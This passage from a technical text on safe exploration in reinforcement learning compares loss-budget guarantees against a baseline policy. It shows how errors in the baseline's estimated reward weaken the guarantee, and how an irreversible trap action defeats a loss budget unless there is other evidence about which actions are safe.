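| What designers must know about the baseline | Its policy, and its performance for the confidence test | Its average reward, and in an MDP its bias span, or estimates of them | Its discount sensitivity τ, and which actions are safe relative to it |
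| Effect of a trap | Visible only if it appears in the data or the model | Excluded by assumption | Covered if every action is safe relative to the baseline |

As the first section showed, a running guarantee on actual rewards limits the discounted shortfall, but the converse doesn't hold. In a bandit, the account also limits the discounted shortfall, even though it uses average rewards instead of actual ones. With μ₀ = 0.5, b = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.0545 for any γ.

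On the other hand, the account is accurate only if the figure for the baseline's reward is accurate. If the designers believe the baseline earns 0.5 when it really earns 0.6, the learner has to average 0.45 instead of 0.54, so the rule would allow it to lose a quarter of the baseline's reward instead of a tenth. This error can't arise with the switching bound, which compares two policies without using the value of either, but that bound depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from records.

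The difference is largest when the environment has a trap. Suppose the learner runs the baseline "always take a" for 100 steps in environment X from the first section. It earns 100 units, so a loss budget of 10% gives it a reserve of 10 units. If it treats the problem as a bandit, trying action b once seems to risk only 0.9 units, so it takes b. After that it earns nothing, even if it returns to the baseline. The rule fails about a dozen steps later and can never hold again.

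To account for the trap correctly, the learner would have to count a loss of 0.9 units for every remaining step. With a million steps left, the budget would let it try b only after nine million steps with the baseline, when it would have little time left to benefit from what it learned. A budget can therefore limit the loss from recoverable mistakes, but avoiding a trap still requires other evidence about which actions are safe.
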